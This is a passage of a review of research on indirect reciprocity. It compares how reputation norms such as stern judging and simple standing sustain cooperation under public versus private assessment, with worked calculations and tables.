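A norm that passes Ohtsuki and Iwasa's tests can survive once everybody follows it, but the tests don't show whether a population would arrive at it. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub let norms compete in a computer simulation of 64 tribes with 64 members each. Each tribe had one of the 256 assessment rules, and its members could use any of the 16 action rules. Each member played one donation game with every other member of the tribe, and the next generation tended to copy those who earned most. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict, and the one with the higher average payoff tended to win. The loser's assessment rule then shifted towards the winner's, one situation at a time, and a few of the winner's members migrated to the losing tribe.

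Pacheco and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each value of b, starting from random norms and action rules. Stern judging became the dominant norm under several models of conflict. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity. In every encounter, one choice is good and the other bad, and a player with a bad reputation can always regain a good one with a single act. They concede that copying a norm one situation at a time is artificial. The simulation also favours norms that raise a whole tribe's income, but norms may not spread that way within a society.

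Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) later asked whether more complicated norms would do better. In *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, they let observers and donors also consider the recipient's previous reputation. This doubles the number of situations, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 assessment rules and 2^8 = 256 action rules. For each assessment rule, they simulated a population of 50 people who started with random action rules, imitated those who did well and occasionally tried something new. With b = 5, c = 1 and error rates of 1%, only about 0.2% of the assessment rules led to help in more than 90% of interactions.

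Stern judging was among them, but simple standing no longer supported much cooperation. This doesn't contradict Ohtsuki and Iwasa's result, because they tested against rare users of one other action rule at a time, whereas here many different action rules are present from the start, including some that depend on the recipient's past.

Santos and colleagues measured a norm's complexity by the number of terms in the shortest logical formula defining a good donor. Image scoring needs one term ("helped"). Simple standing needs two ("helped, or the recipient was bad") and stern judging four ("helped and the recipient was good, or refused and the recipient was bad"). The most complex norms need 32. No norm more complex than stern judging produced appreciably more cooperation. When using complex action rules also lowered people's payoffs, norms that depended on past reputations did worst.

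The successful norms followed the same pattern when a recipient's present and previous reputations matched. Donors became good if they helped a consistently good recipient and bad if they refused. Good donors stayed good if they refused a consistently bad recipient and became bad if they helped. Only four of the leading eight fit this pattern (L2, L5, L6 and L8), because the others don't condemn a good donor for helping a bad recipient. So one of the three free assessments appears to be constrained when many action rules compete. Santos and colleagues identified the pattern for one set of parameters, though the ranking of the leading eight changed little when they varied population size, benefits and errors.

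### Leaving judgment partly to chance

Under the norms considered so far, the same situation always leads to the same verdict. Murase and Hilbe also studied stochastic norms, under which a donor is judged good with some probability. One example is consistent standing with three changes. A good donor who refuses to help a good recipient stays good 30% of the time. A good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient stays good only half the time. A bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good 70% of the time.

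Cooperation is still stable for any b larger than c. A refusal leads to a bad reputation with probability 0.7, but recovery then takes 1/0.7 attempts on average, so the expected loss is still b. But mistakes do more damage. By Murase and Hilbe's formula, one mistaken refusal now leads to 3.5 further refusals on average, compared with one under the leading eight.

They found a similar trade-off when interactions could also change the recipient's reputation. If bad recipients become good after someone has refused them once, each bad player causes half a refusal on average instead of one. But a bad reputation then reduces a player's payoff by only half as much, so b must be more than 2c. Allowing such changes produces 524,800 distinct deterministic norms, of which 2,944 pass both tests. None of them is stable at a lower benefit than the leading eight, though some recover from mistakes faster.

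Adding chance to image scoring can also partly repair it. Under "generous scoring", helping is always good and refusing is good with probability 1 − c/b, or 80% for b = 5 and c = 1. Refusing saves 1 but carries a one-in-five chance of losing 5, so helping and refusing have the same expected payoff. Glynatsi and colleagues call norms of this type "equalizers", because a rare player gets the same payoff as everyone else whatever action rule they use. This prevents rare players from gaining an advantage, but the population can still drift away from discrimination.

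### Reputations that change gradually

Under all these norms, a single act can turn a good reputation bad. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, tested whether people's judgments change this abruptly. They collected 1,850 responses in Japan to stories such as one about a restaurant worker who asks a colleague to take over a night shift. The colleague either agreed or refused, and each of the two had a good reputation, a bad one or none. Each participant read one of the 18 resulting stories and rated the person who had agreed or refused.

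The ratings fell into three groups, which Yamamoto and colleagues labelled good, neutral and bad. Helping appeared to raise a donor's reputation by one step, whoever the recipient was. Refusing a good or neutral recipient lowered it by one step, while refusing a bad one left it unchanged. A good donor who refused a good recipient became neutral, and would become bad only after a second refusal.

Yamamoto and colleagues describe this as an extension of L1. It differs from stern judging because participants approved of helping bad people. But the evidence for gradual change is indirect. Participants rated the donor only once, after reading a description of the donor's character, so the study did not measure how much the act itself changed their opinion.

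The researchers then tested the rule in a mathematical model with b = 3 and c = 1. The best outcome occurred when 2% of intended help failed and new players with random action rules arrived at a rate of 2%. Most players then helped good and neutral recipients but not bad ones, and nearly everyone cooperated. With 5% failures and 1% newcomers, most players helped only neutral recipients, and only about a third of interactions led to help.

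Even the good outcome may be less secure than it looks, because the model's eight action rules depend only on the recipient's reputation, whereas Ohtsuki and Iwasa's also depend on the donor's. A player with a good reputation could refuse to help good recipients, then help them when the player's own reputation is neutral. Apart from errors, this player would alternate between good and neutral, always receive help but give it only half the time, and so earn more than the tolerant majority. Nowak and Sigmund's simulations had the same problem when donors could stop helping once their own score was high enough.

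### Why the results need public assessment

*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) calls the assumption that everyone agrees on reputations rather extreme, but says it makes the mathematics far simpler. The list of eight depends on this assumption in two ways. First, Murase and Hilbe had to test only other action rules because, under public assessment, a single person who judges by a different rule cannot change anyone's reputation. If people judge for themselves, those with a different assessment rule may help different people and earn more. Second, recovery from A's mistake requires everyone to know that A was bad when C refused.

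The exact error thresholds, the trade-off between stability and recovery, and the success of stern judging in both sets of simulations all rest on the same assumption of public reputations. Santos and colleagues let individuals misread a public reputation 1% of the time, but everyone still shared any new reputation that resulted. In 2007, Ohtsuki and Iwasa allowed a few private errors about reputations and found that discriminators and unconditional cooperators could then coexist stably under simple standing, stern judging and shunning. Disagreements cannot accumulate in either model, as they would if an observer who still thought A was good judged C bad for refusing to help A.

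## Private opinions and the spread of disagreement

Public assessment works as if a central authority watched everyone and announced who is good and who is bad, as *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out. Under private assessment, people judge for themselves, based on what they saw and what they already thought of the recipient, so two people can follow the same norm and still disagree about a third person.

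Researchers record these opinions in an image matrix, a table with a row for each observer and a column for each person observed. Each cell contains the observer's current opinion of that person. Under public assessment, all the entries in a column are the same, so one row describes the whole population. Under private assessment, the rows can differ, and a population of 100 has 9,900 separate opinions of other people, any of which can affect how someone judges the next act.

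### How one misperception spreads

Suppose that everyone follows stern judging and that everyone thinks everyone else good.

1. Bob helps somebody. Alice sees this correctly, but Charlie mistakes it for a refusal, so Charlie alone now thinks Bob is bad.
2. Dana, who thinks Bob is good, helps him. Alice sees Dana help a good person and judges her good. Charlie sees her help a bad person and judges her bad.
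3. Erin helps Dana. Alice judges Erin good, and Charlie judges her bad.

Charlie made one mistake and then applied the norm correctly, but he now disagrees with Alice about three people. If Charlie himself refuses to help Bob, he will think the refusal was justified, but everyone else will think Charlie is bad.

Under simple standing, the disagreement would have stopped at step 2, because helping is good whatever the recipient's reputation. Alice and Charlie would still have disagreed about Bob, but both would have thought Dana good. Under this norm, a disagreement about a recipient affects opinions of the donor only when the donor refuses to help.

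We can calculate how fast disagreement grows under stern judging if we assume that everyone sees every act, each player is a donor once per round, and each observer makes an assessment error 2% of the time. Let d be the chance that two observers disagree about a given person.

- Two observers who agree about the recipient will agree about the donor, unless exactly one of them makes an error. The chance of that is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.92%.
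- Two observers who disagree about the recipient will disagree about the donor, whatever the donor does, unless exactly one of them makes an error. They therefore disagree 96.08% of the time.
- In the next round, d' = 0.0392(1 − d) + 0.9608d = 0.0392 + 0.9216d.

Two observers who start in complete agreement disagree about 4% of people after one round, 17% after five, 28% after ten and 40% after twenty. Disagreement eventually settles at 50%, the same as if they had tossed coins. Rarer errors slow the rise but do not change the final level.

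Cooperation falls as well. Apart from errors, an observer judges a donor good only if they agreed about the recipient. The share of good opinions therefore falls from 98% after the first round to 73% after the tenth and 50% in the long run, when donors help only half the time. Uchida and Sasaki (2013) proved, by analyzing the image matrix, that under stern judging with private information and assessment errors, people end up thinking each other good at random, with probability one half.

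Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, simulated image matrices for 100 people with error rates of 10%. They define a person's "goodness" as the share of the population that thinks that person is good. Under simple standing and image scoring, the matrices had vertical stripes because most observers agreed that certain people were good and others bad. Under stern judging, the matrices had no such stripes, and everyone's goodness was close to one half. A discriminator in such a population still follows the norm exactly, but doing so no longer distinguishes people who help from people who don't.

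### Which of the leading eight survive

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all eight norms under private assessment, where observers could misperceive or miss acts. Most of the norms, including simple standing and stern judging, failed to evolve. Those that did evolve could not sustain full cooperation, and help could fall considerably when errors were common.

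Fujimoto and Ohtsuki reached a less pessimistic conclusion in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023). They assumed that everyone sees every act, and asked whether a few unconditional cooperators or defectors could invade a large population that follows one of the norms. The results depend on two of the three assessments that can be either good or bad under public assessment.

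| Norms | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | How often donors help | Benefit-to-cost ratios at which the norm resists both invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3 (simple standing), L4, L7 (Staying) | good | good or bad | almost always, if errors are rare | between 1 and 2 |
| L2, L5 | bad | good | about 80% of the time | a wider range |
| L6 (stern judging), L8 | bad | bad | half the time or less | none for L6; only very high ratios for L8 |

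Under the four norms in the first row, observers who disagree about a recipient still agree that a good donor who helps that recipient remains good. Under the other four, they disagree about the donor too, so disagreement spreads. It does less damage under L2 and L5, because an observer who thinks the donor is bad will think the donor is good after the donor helps anyone. This is not true under L6 and L8. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, which allows intermediate values of reputation and help, also found that the leading eight recover from a single disagreement at different speeds.

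The window between 1 and 2 applies when donors always carry out what they intend and assessment errors are very rare. Defectors are no threat under these conditions, so the lower limit only requires that b exceed c. The upper limit comes from unconditional cooperators, and we can derive it by assuming that observers err 1% of the time.

1. In a population of discriminators who follow simple standing, about 2% of opinions are bad. Half of these are plain misjudgments of people who have just helped. The other half concern donors who refused because they had themselves misjudged the recipient, which nearly everyone else regards as unjustified.
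2. A discriminator therefore helps 98% of the time and receives help 98% of the time, for a payoff of 0.98(b − c).
3. An unconditional cooperator never refuses anyone, so only the plain misjudgments remain. The payoff is 0.99b − c.
4. Discriminators earn more if 0.02c is greater than 0.01b, which means that b must be less than 2c.

Compared with unconditional cooperators, discriminators save c twice in every hundred turns but lose b once. With b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators earn 3.92 and unconditional cooperators earn 3.95, so the example used throughout lies well outside the window. Discriminators don't have this problem under public assessment because everyone shares the same opinions, even mistaken ones, so nobody refuses a recipient whom the others think good.

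Cooperation becomes less secure here as helping becomes more valuable, because of second-order free riding. Unconditional cooperators benefit when discriminators refuse to help defectors, without risking their own reputations by refusing anyone. As unconditional cooperators become more common, defectors have more people to exploit.

The limits also depend on which invaders are possible. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023), Fujimoto and Ohtsuki compared the 16 assessment rules that ignore the donor's own reputation. Everyone was a discriminator, but invaders could judge people by a different rule. Only three rules were ever stable: simple standing, shunning and a rule that judges everybody bad. Shunning produces almost no help when errors are rare, so simple standing was the only stable rule that supported cooperation.

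With an assessment error rate of 10%, simple standing was stable for b/c between about 1.92 and 4.38. People who judged by image scoring could invade below this range, and people who intended to judge everybody good could invade above it. The range widened as errors became rarer. But the latter group still misjudged one person in ten, so they refused to help that person and damaged their own reputations. By the same kind of calculation, a player who never refused anyone could invade once b/c reached about 2.2, which would leave a much smaller stable range at this error rate.

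Simple standing can thus be stable in theory even though it failed in the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference to what each study measured. Their own study tested whether rare invaders earn more than the residents of a very large population. Hilbe and colleagues simulated a partly random process, in which a new strategy can sometimes take over even when it does slightly worse. Under simple standing, discriminators and unconditional cooperators earn nearly the same, so chance can easily determine which one prevails. Hilbe and colleagues also let people miss some acts, so they shared less experience and had more to disagree about.

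### Why discrimination doesn't pay when opinions are independent

In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024), Murase and Hilbe proved a more general result. They considered an extreme case called solitary observation, in which only one randomly chosen person sees each act and updates an opinion. Two people then never form their opinions from the same event, so Alice's opinion of Bob is independent of Charlie's.

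Suppose everyone in a large population follows the same norm except for one deviant, who helps a fraction p of recipients, chosen either at random or by some elaborate rule.

1. Let h be the share of all opinions that are good. Whoever observes the deviant thinks the recipient good with probability h, regardless of what the deviant thinks.
2. The deviant's choice of recipients therefore has no effect on the deviant's reputation. Only p matters.
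3. Each increase in p raises the amount of help the deviant receives in proportion: help received = P_b × p + P_0. The slope P_b is the extra help that comes back for each act of help given, and P_0 is what someone who never helps still receives.
4. The deviant's payoff is b(P_b × p + P_0) − cp, or (bP_b − c)p + bP_0.

This is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at one end. If bP_b is greater than c, it is best always to help, and if it is less than c, it is best never to help. Discriminating can at best match the better of the two, and does so only when bP_b equals c exactly, as under generous scoring.

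Suppose Alice is deciding whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. She would like to act on Charlie's opinion of Bob, because Charlie may later decide whether to help her. But she knows only her own opinion, and she can't infer his from it. If she helps the people she thinks are good and refuses the others, her choices look random to Charlie.

### The slope under four norms

When everyone else is a discriminator, the slope is

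P_b = h × (reputational gain from helping a good recipient) + (1 − h) × (reputational gain from helping a bad recipient).

The reputational gain from helping is the probability that the observer judges the donor good after help, minus the probability after a refusal. With an assessment error rate of 2%, the gain is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 under a norm where helping is good and refusing is bad. It is −0.96 under the reverse norm, and zero under a norm where both are good or both are bad.

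Under stern judging, an observer considers a donor bad when they disagree about the recipient, which happens with probability 2h(1 − h). Allowing for errors, h = 0.98 − 0.96 × 2h(1 − h), which gives h = 0.5. Helping therefore improves a donor's reputation half the time and harms it half the time. The slope is 0.5 × 0.96 − 0.5 × 0.96 = 0, so nobody gains by helping and defection is always best.

Under simple standing, an observer thinks a donor is bad only when the donor thought the recipient was bad and the observer thought the recipient was good. This happens with probability h(1 − h), so h = 0.98 − 0.96h(1 − h), which gives h = 0.875. Helping someone the observer thinks is bad brings no gain, because refusing is just as acceptable. The slope is 0.875 × 0.96 = 0.84, so always helping is best when b/c is above 1/0.84, or about 1.19.

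The same formulas give the results for the other two norms.

| Norm | Share of good opinions, h | Slope, P_b | Always helping is best if b/c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 0.875 | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| Image scoring | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Shunning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 51 |
| Stern judging | 0.50 | 0 | never |

For b = 5 and c = 1, over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a discriminator under simple standing earns 3.5, an unconditional cooperator 3.9 and a defector 0.7. Discriminators do much better than defectors, so reputation still works against the most obvious cheats. But when Alice refuses someone she thinks bad, seven out of eight observers think that person good, so she saves 1 by refusing and loses 4.2 on average.

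Murase and Hilbe checked the straight-line relation in simulations of 100 players under these four norms. The deviant either helped at random with a fixed probability or followed one of the deterministic norms. In every case, how much help the deviant received depended only on how often it helped others.

### What the theorem assumes

The result doesn't depend on having only two reputations. It also holds when reputations have three or more levels, when observers consider the donor's own reputation, and when an act changes the recipient's reputation as well. More complicated norms don't help because the missing information is about what the observer thinks. Other assumptions do matter:

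- Only one person observes each act. If several people see the same act, their opinions become correlated, and Alice's opinion of Bob is then some guide to Charlie's. Discriminating can then be strictly better than always helping or never helping.
- Observers sometimes make errors. This guarantees that the long-run share of good opinions is the same wherever the population starts. Without errors, a population that follows stern judging and starts in full agreement would stay there, and h would be 1 instead of 0.5. But a single disagreement would be enough to start the decline.
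- Players interact for long enough that starting reputations stop mattering. If lives are short, payoffs also depend on what people think of newcomers, and the formula no longer describes them.
- Donors and recipients meet at random in one large population. Murase and Hilbe note that cooperation might still evolve with independent opinions if the population were divided into groups.
- There are at most two strategies in the population at any time. The theorem doesn't cover mixtures of three or more.

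In a population that follows simple standing, discriminators help 87.5% of the time. Suppose some players instead help a random 87.5% of recipients. Observers can't tell the two types apart, so both always earn the same payoff, however many random helpers there are. The random helpers can therefore become common by chance, even though they do nothing to stop defectors.

When everyone sees every act, observers can tell discriminators from players who help at random, because they can see that discriminators' refusals are aimed at people with bad reputations. In Murase and Hilbe's simulations of that case, discriminators helped 96% of the time and earned more than players who helped just as often but at random.

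### How agreement restores stability

Murase and Hilbe cover the range from independent opinions to public assessment with a measure of agreement, h_G, which is the chance that a second observer thinks someone good given that a first one does. If opinions are independent, the first observer's opinion provides no information about the second's, so h_G equals h, the overall chance that an observer thinks someone good. Under public assessment, h_G is 1.

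Let h be the chance that Alice thinks Bob good. Let h_G be the chance that Charlie thinks Bob good when Alice does, and let h_B be the chance that Charlie thinks Bob good when Alice thinks him bad. The chance that Alice thinks Bob good and Charlie thinks him bad must equal the chance of the reverse, so h(1 − h_G) = (1 − h)h_B. For a given h, h_G therefore determines h_B, which falls below h as h_G rises above it.

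Take simple standing with an error rate of 2% and h_G = 0.98, which gives h = 0.96 and h_B of about 0.5. Alice should discriminate if two conditions hold:

1. Helping must pay when she thinks Bob good. Charlie then agrees 98% of the time, so helping brings her 0.96 × 0.98 × b on average, or 0.94b. This exceeds c if b/c is above 1.06.
2. Refusing must pay when she thinks Bob bad. Charlie then disagrees with her half the time, so refusing costs her 0.96 × 0.5 × b, or 0.48b. This is less than c if b/c is below 2.08.

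So discriminating is the best action rule for b/c between 1.06 and 2.08. With independent opinions, both limits are 1.19, which leaves no range. The table applies Murase and Hilbe's formulas to other levels of agreement, still with an error rate of 2%.

| Opinion agreement, h_G | Simple standing is stable for b/c | Stern judging is stable for b/c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | no range | above 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 1.10 to 1.45 | above 1.16 |
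| 0.98 | 1.06 to 2.08 | above 1.09 |
| 0.99 | 1.05 to 3.15 | above 1.06 |
| 1 | above 1.04 | above 1.04 |

The last row matches the threshold that Glynatsi and colleagues derived for public assessment. In the other rows, stern judging looks much better than simple standing. With b = 5 and c = 1, it requires an h_G of only about 0.60, whereas simple standing requires about 0.995. Stern judging has no upper limit on b/c because unconditional cooperators lose reputation when they help people whom others consider bad.

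But h_G depends partly on the norm itself. Murase and Hilbe found that in a population of 100 where everyone saw every act, with 2% errors, h_G was about 0.98 under simple standing and 0.5 under stern judging. Simple standing produces nearly as much agreement as it requires, which is a great deal. Stern judging requires less, but the agreement it produces is no better than chance. This explains the conflicting results for stern judging, which does best in models that assume agreement and worst in many of those where agreement has to arise from people's own observations.

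A population that follows stern judging therefore needs another source of agreement, such as gossip or a public institution. A norm that partly forgives helping the bad can also produce more agreement. Murase and Hilbe studied one such norm, halfway between simple standing and stern judging, and varied the share of players who saw each act. The range of b/c at which the norm was stable narrowed as this share fell, and disappeared as the number of observers per act approached one.

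They suggest that this may limit the size of groups that can rely on indirect reciprocity, since opinions should be easier to align in small groups. Larger groups also cooperated less in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, but because donors knew fewer reputations. Here, differing opinions could make cooperation fail in a large group even if everyone had an opinion of everyone else.

Sufficient agreement doesn't guarantee that a norm is stable. The ranges in the table apply to deviants who judge people as everyone else does and differ only in whom they help. A deviant with a different assessment rule might agree with other people more often, so others would condemn fewer of that deviant's refusals to help. Murase and Hilbe acknowledge that such a deviant might invade.

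Cooperation can also survive when players form opinions independently. Under simple standing, unconditional cooperators earn more than discriminators when rare but less when common, so the two can settle into a stable mixture. Earlier studies found that this mixture can keep out defectors even under solitary observation. But those studies tested few other invaders, and Murase and Hilbe left open whether the mixture could also withstand players who help at random.

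## Norms that tolerate disagreement

The independence theorem leaves a few ways for cooperation to survive among people who form their own opinions and never discuss them. Their opinions might come to agree anyway, several strategies might limit one another's spread, or another mechanism, such as competition between groups, might protect cooperators. Researchers have tried several changes to the way people judge and act, with mixed success.

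### Random generosity

In direct reciprocity, tit for tat handles errors better if players occasionally help a partner who has just refused them. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tested whether similar generosity could keep the leading eight from failing. With "assessment generosity", an observer who would normally judge a donor bad sometimes judges the donor good. With "action generosity", a donor who would normally refuse sometimes helps.

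The simulation had 90 players. A third followed L1, a third always helped and a third never helped. Observers misperceived 5% of acts, and generous players were generous 5% of the time.

| Version of L1 | L1 players think each other bad | L1 players think defectors good |
|---|---|---|
| No generosity | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Assessment generosity | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Action generosity | 10.9% | 7.4% |

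Assessment generosity makes both kinds of mistake more common. Suppose Alice generously decides that Bob, a defector, is good. Charlie doesn't know this, so he refuses Bob, and Alice thinks Charlie is bad. Generous help doesn't cause this problem because everyone can see the help. But it still costs the donor c, and some of it goes to defectors. Under norms such as stern judging, it can also damage the donor's reputation.

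When players could also imitate more successful strategies, with b = 5 and c = 1, a population using L1 without generosity consisted of defectors 66% of the time. Action generosity raised this to 67% and assessment generosity to 79%. Only Staying gained from action generosity, and its share rose from 24% to 27%. Random generosity therefore does little or nothing to align opinions, and it increases disagreement when people judge privately.

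### Scores instead of labels

Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) had more success with finer-grained reputations in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. Each observer gives each person a score from −5 to +5 and considers anyone with a score of 0 or above good. Observers still judge acts by one of the leading eight norms, but they add one point for a good act and subtract one for a bad act. If Charlie misperceives something Bob did, he may lower Bob's score from 5 to 4, but he and Alice will both still think Bob is good. They will therefore agree on how to judge the next person who helps Bob or refuses to.

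In simulations with a 5% error rate, where each player saw 90% of acts, L1, L2 and L7 each made up more than 80% of the population on average when they competed separately against unconditional cooperators and defectors. L8 reached almost 70%. With a 10% error rate, donors still helped about 85% of the time under L1, L2 and L7.

The other four norms, including simple standing and stern judging, still failed. Under these norms, a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient is judged to have done good, so defectors can gain points by refusing one another. In a population of defectors, an observer adds a point to the donor's score whenever the recipient seems bad and subtracts one whenever the recipient seems good, so scores drift up and down and about half the defectors look good at any time. A newcomer who discriminates helps these defectors and gets nothing back. Under L1, L2, L7 and L8, by contrast,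 a defector with a bad reputation keeps losing points. Schmid and colleagues conclude that successful norms must not be "gullible" in this way.

A finer scale can do worse, because a defector with a high score takes longer to lose it. The four successful norms did best with an intermediate number of levels. Going from two levels to three reduced L2's share from 89% to 46%.

Scores help in these simulations because nearly everyone sees the same acts, so small differences in score seldom become differences of opinion. If each act had only one observer, the independence theorem would still apply. The model also requires everyone to use the same scale. Unconditional cooperators can still become common by chance, so the successful norms are common mainly because they readily replace defectors afterwards.

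### Judging from the donor's point of view

In *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019) proposed that observers take the donor's opinion of the recipient into account. If Alice refuses Bob because she thinks he is bad, Charlie treats her refusal as justified even if he thinks Bob is good. An observer judges this way with probability E, for empathy, and otherwise uses their own opinion of the recipient, as in the earlier models.

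Suppose everyone discriminates and judges by stern judging, donors always do what they intend and observers make assessment errors 2% of the time. An observer who adopts the donor's opinion always approves of a discriminator, apart from errors. The share of good opinions, h, is therefore given by

h = 0.98 − 0.96 × (1 − E) × 2h(1 − h).

With no empathy, h is 50%, as before. It rises to 87.5% when E is one half and to 98% when E is 1. At E = 1, the model is equivalent to one in which opinions never differ.

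In simulations of 100 players, stern judging produced the most cooperation when E was high, and image scoring produced the most when E was close to zero. Image scoring produced the same amount of cooperation at every level of E because observers who use it ignore the recipient's reputation.

Empathy avoids the result of the independence theorem without making opinions more correlated. If Charlie judges Alice by her own opinion of Bob, Alice no longer needs to know Charlie's opinion of him.

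The model assumes that Charlie knows what Alice thinks of Bob. If he inferred her opinion from her refusal to help Bob, he would have to excuse every refusal, including a defector's. Asking her wouldn't solve the problem, because a defector could always claim to have thought Bob bad. Empathy seems to require honest communication, or enough knowledge of what Alice has seen to work out her opinion.

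Empathy also has to spread, and Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that under shunning, whether it does depends on how much of it a population starts with. With b = 5, c = 1 and 2% errors, their formula gives a threshold of about E = 0.19. Selection favours more empathy above this threshold until everyone is fully empathetic, while below it empathy disappears and defectors take over.

### Looking twice and forgiving once

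Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (*The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, 2024) modelled observers who each look at several of a person's past acts before forming a private opinion of them. In the simplest successful version, which the researchers call "look twice, forgive once", the observer looks at two randomly chosen acts and considers the person good if at least one was good.

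The table uses their equations to give the share of opinions that are good in a population of discriminators, when 2% of intended help fails and 2% of assessments are wrong.

| How observers form an opinion | Image scoring | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| One act | 34% | 50% |
| Two acts, both must be good | less than 0.1% | 32% |
| Two acts, one good act is enough | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Looking twice without forgiving increases disagreement, because each observer has two chances to see something bad. If each of Alice's acts independently has a 4% chance of looking bad to an observer, the chance that at least one of two acts looks bad is about 8%. With forgiveness, observers agree much more often, even if no two of them see the same acts.

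1. Two observers who each judge her by a single act disagree about her about 8% of the time.
2. An observer who looks twice and forgives once thinks her bad only if both acts look bad, which has a chance of 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%.
3. Two such observers therefore disagree about her only about 0.3% of the time.
4. When they judge people who deal with Alice, they now seldom disagree about whether she deserved help, so fewer of those people's acts look bad.

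Defectors benefit much less. Under image scoring, a defector looks good only when an observer misperceives at least one of two refusals, which happens about 4% of the time.

With b = 5 and c = 1, "look twice, forgive once" was stable against both unconditional cooperators and defectors under image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning. But it still has trouble spreading when it is rare. Under stern judging, observers who look twice would consider about 62% of a population of defectors good, because defectors appear justified when they refuse to help people who seem bad. A lone discriminator would therefore help most of them and get no help in return.

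Michel-Mata and colleagues let players who looked at between two and ten acts compete. All of them required half of the acts they looked at to be good, and those who looked at only two usually won. A player who looks at more acts recognises generally helpful people more reliably, but this also lets less informed players occasionally refuse to help without losing their good reputations. Players could evolve to look at more acts when errors were frequent or benefits were high.

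Populations in which some people used image scoring and others used stern judging could also sustain cooperation. Both groups agree about how to treat good recipients, and forgiving one bad act helps when they disagree about how to treat bad ones. Once everyone was a discriminator of some kind, donors intended to help more than 97.5% of the time.

### Agreement without shared information

Looking twice makes Alice and Charlie agree only because both now think nearly everyone good. Alice rarely thinks a fellow discriminator bad. When she does, she has usually seen two unlucky acts that Charlie didn't see, so she can't infer his opinion from hers. In the notation of *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, h has risen close to 1, but h_G is no higher than h.

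The straight-line relation between helping and being helped no longer holds, because observers now judge acts in pairs. A single refusal does little harm to an otherwise helpful person, while frequent refusals do a lot. The best policy may then be to refuse occasionally. Under image scoring, with b = 5, c = 1 and the same 2% errors, the payoffs for one turn as donor and one as recipient are:

| Strategy in a population that looks twice and forgives once | Payoff |
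|---|---|
| Discriminator | 3.913 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 3.912 |
| Unconditional defector | 0.19 |
| Player who helps a random 93% of recipients | 3.935 |

The random helper earns the most, so the strategy isn't evolutionarily stable once such players are possible. Michel-Mata and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested the strategy against random helpers under image scoring. They also found that it can be fixed if a minority of discriminators require both acts to be good, because players then lose more by refusing at random. This mixture of strict and forgiving discriminators resisted defectors and every random helper they tried.

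So this proposal relies on both a mixture of strategies and greater agreement. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, had found the stable mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators described earlier, but that mixture has no strict discriminators to lower the payoff from random refusals.

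### Competition between groups

Most of these studies tested a norm against only a few rivals. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, used a supercomputer to let all the norms in Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search compete under private assessment. There are 2,080 of them if norms that differ only in swapping the labels "good" and "bad" count as one. In a population of 50 where everyone saw every act, donors helped less than 20% of the time.

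L1, L2 and L7 had all done well when competing only against unconditional cooperators and defectors. When every norm was available, they could still replace defectors, but other lenient norms or unconditional cooperators then replaced them, often by chance, which let defectors return.

Murase and Hilbe then divided the population into many groups of 50. Players interacted only within their own group and usually imitated its members, but occasionally copied someone from another group, especially someone who earned more. Nearly full cooperation now evolved over a wide range of benefits and error rates. When Murase and Hilbe allowed only norms that ignore the donor's own reputation, cooperation usually stayed below 50%.

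L1 was often the most successful norm. Under L1, helping is always good, and refusing is bad unless a good donor refuses a bad recipient. Defectors therefore can't improve their reputations by refusing each other.

Group structure helps sustain cooperation because, when there are many groups, a few groups of defectors always survive and prevent unconditional cooperators from taking over everywhere. With too few groups, cooperation breaks down again.

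Group structure is an additional mechanism of the kind the independence theorem allows. But members of a group also see all the same acts, so their opinions are correlated. The simulations therefore don't show that group structure would be enough if opinions were independent.

### When judgment matches conduct

In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) reached a different conclusion about which norms are best. They examined 1,048,576 combinations of assessment and action rules, in which an observer can consider both players' reputations and actions. Besides the donation game, they studied other games in which mutual cooperation is best for the pair. These included stag hunts, in which each player does best by doing whatever the other does, and snowdrift games, in which the best reply to someone who won't cooperate is to cooperate.

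In the combinations that were both highly cooperative and highly stable, good players cooperated with good partners and refused bad ones, and observers approved of exactly those who followed the action rule. Peña and colleagues call such assessment rules "consistent". Among the leading eight, only L2 and stern judging are consistent. As errors became very rare, L2 was the only one of the eight that remained stable in every game. Under L2, bad players cooperate with everyone to make amends, which can yield a higher payoff than stern judging's refusals in some snowdrift games.

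L1 is inconsistent because observers approve when a good donor helps a bad recipient, even though its action rule is to refuse. Unconditional cooperators can exploit this leniency in stag hunts, but under private assessment it stops disagreements from spreading.

Peña and colleagues assumed public assessment, so their results don't show whether consistency helps when opinions differ. When opinions are private, consistency becomes ambiguous. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is bad and Charlie thinks he is good. If Alice refuses to help Bob, she follows the action rule according to her opinion of him but not according to Charlie's. Under stern judging, Charlie therefore condemns her, even though he would have done the same if he had shared her opinion.

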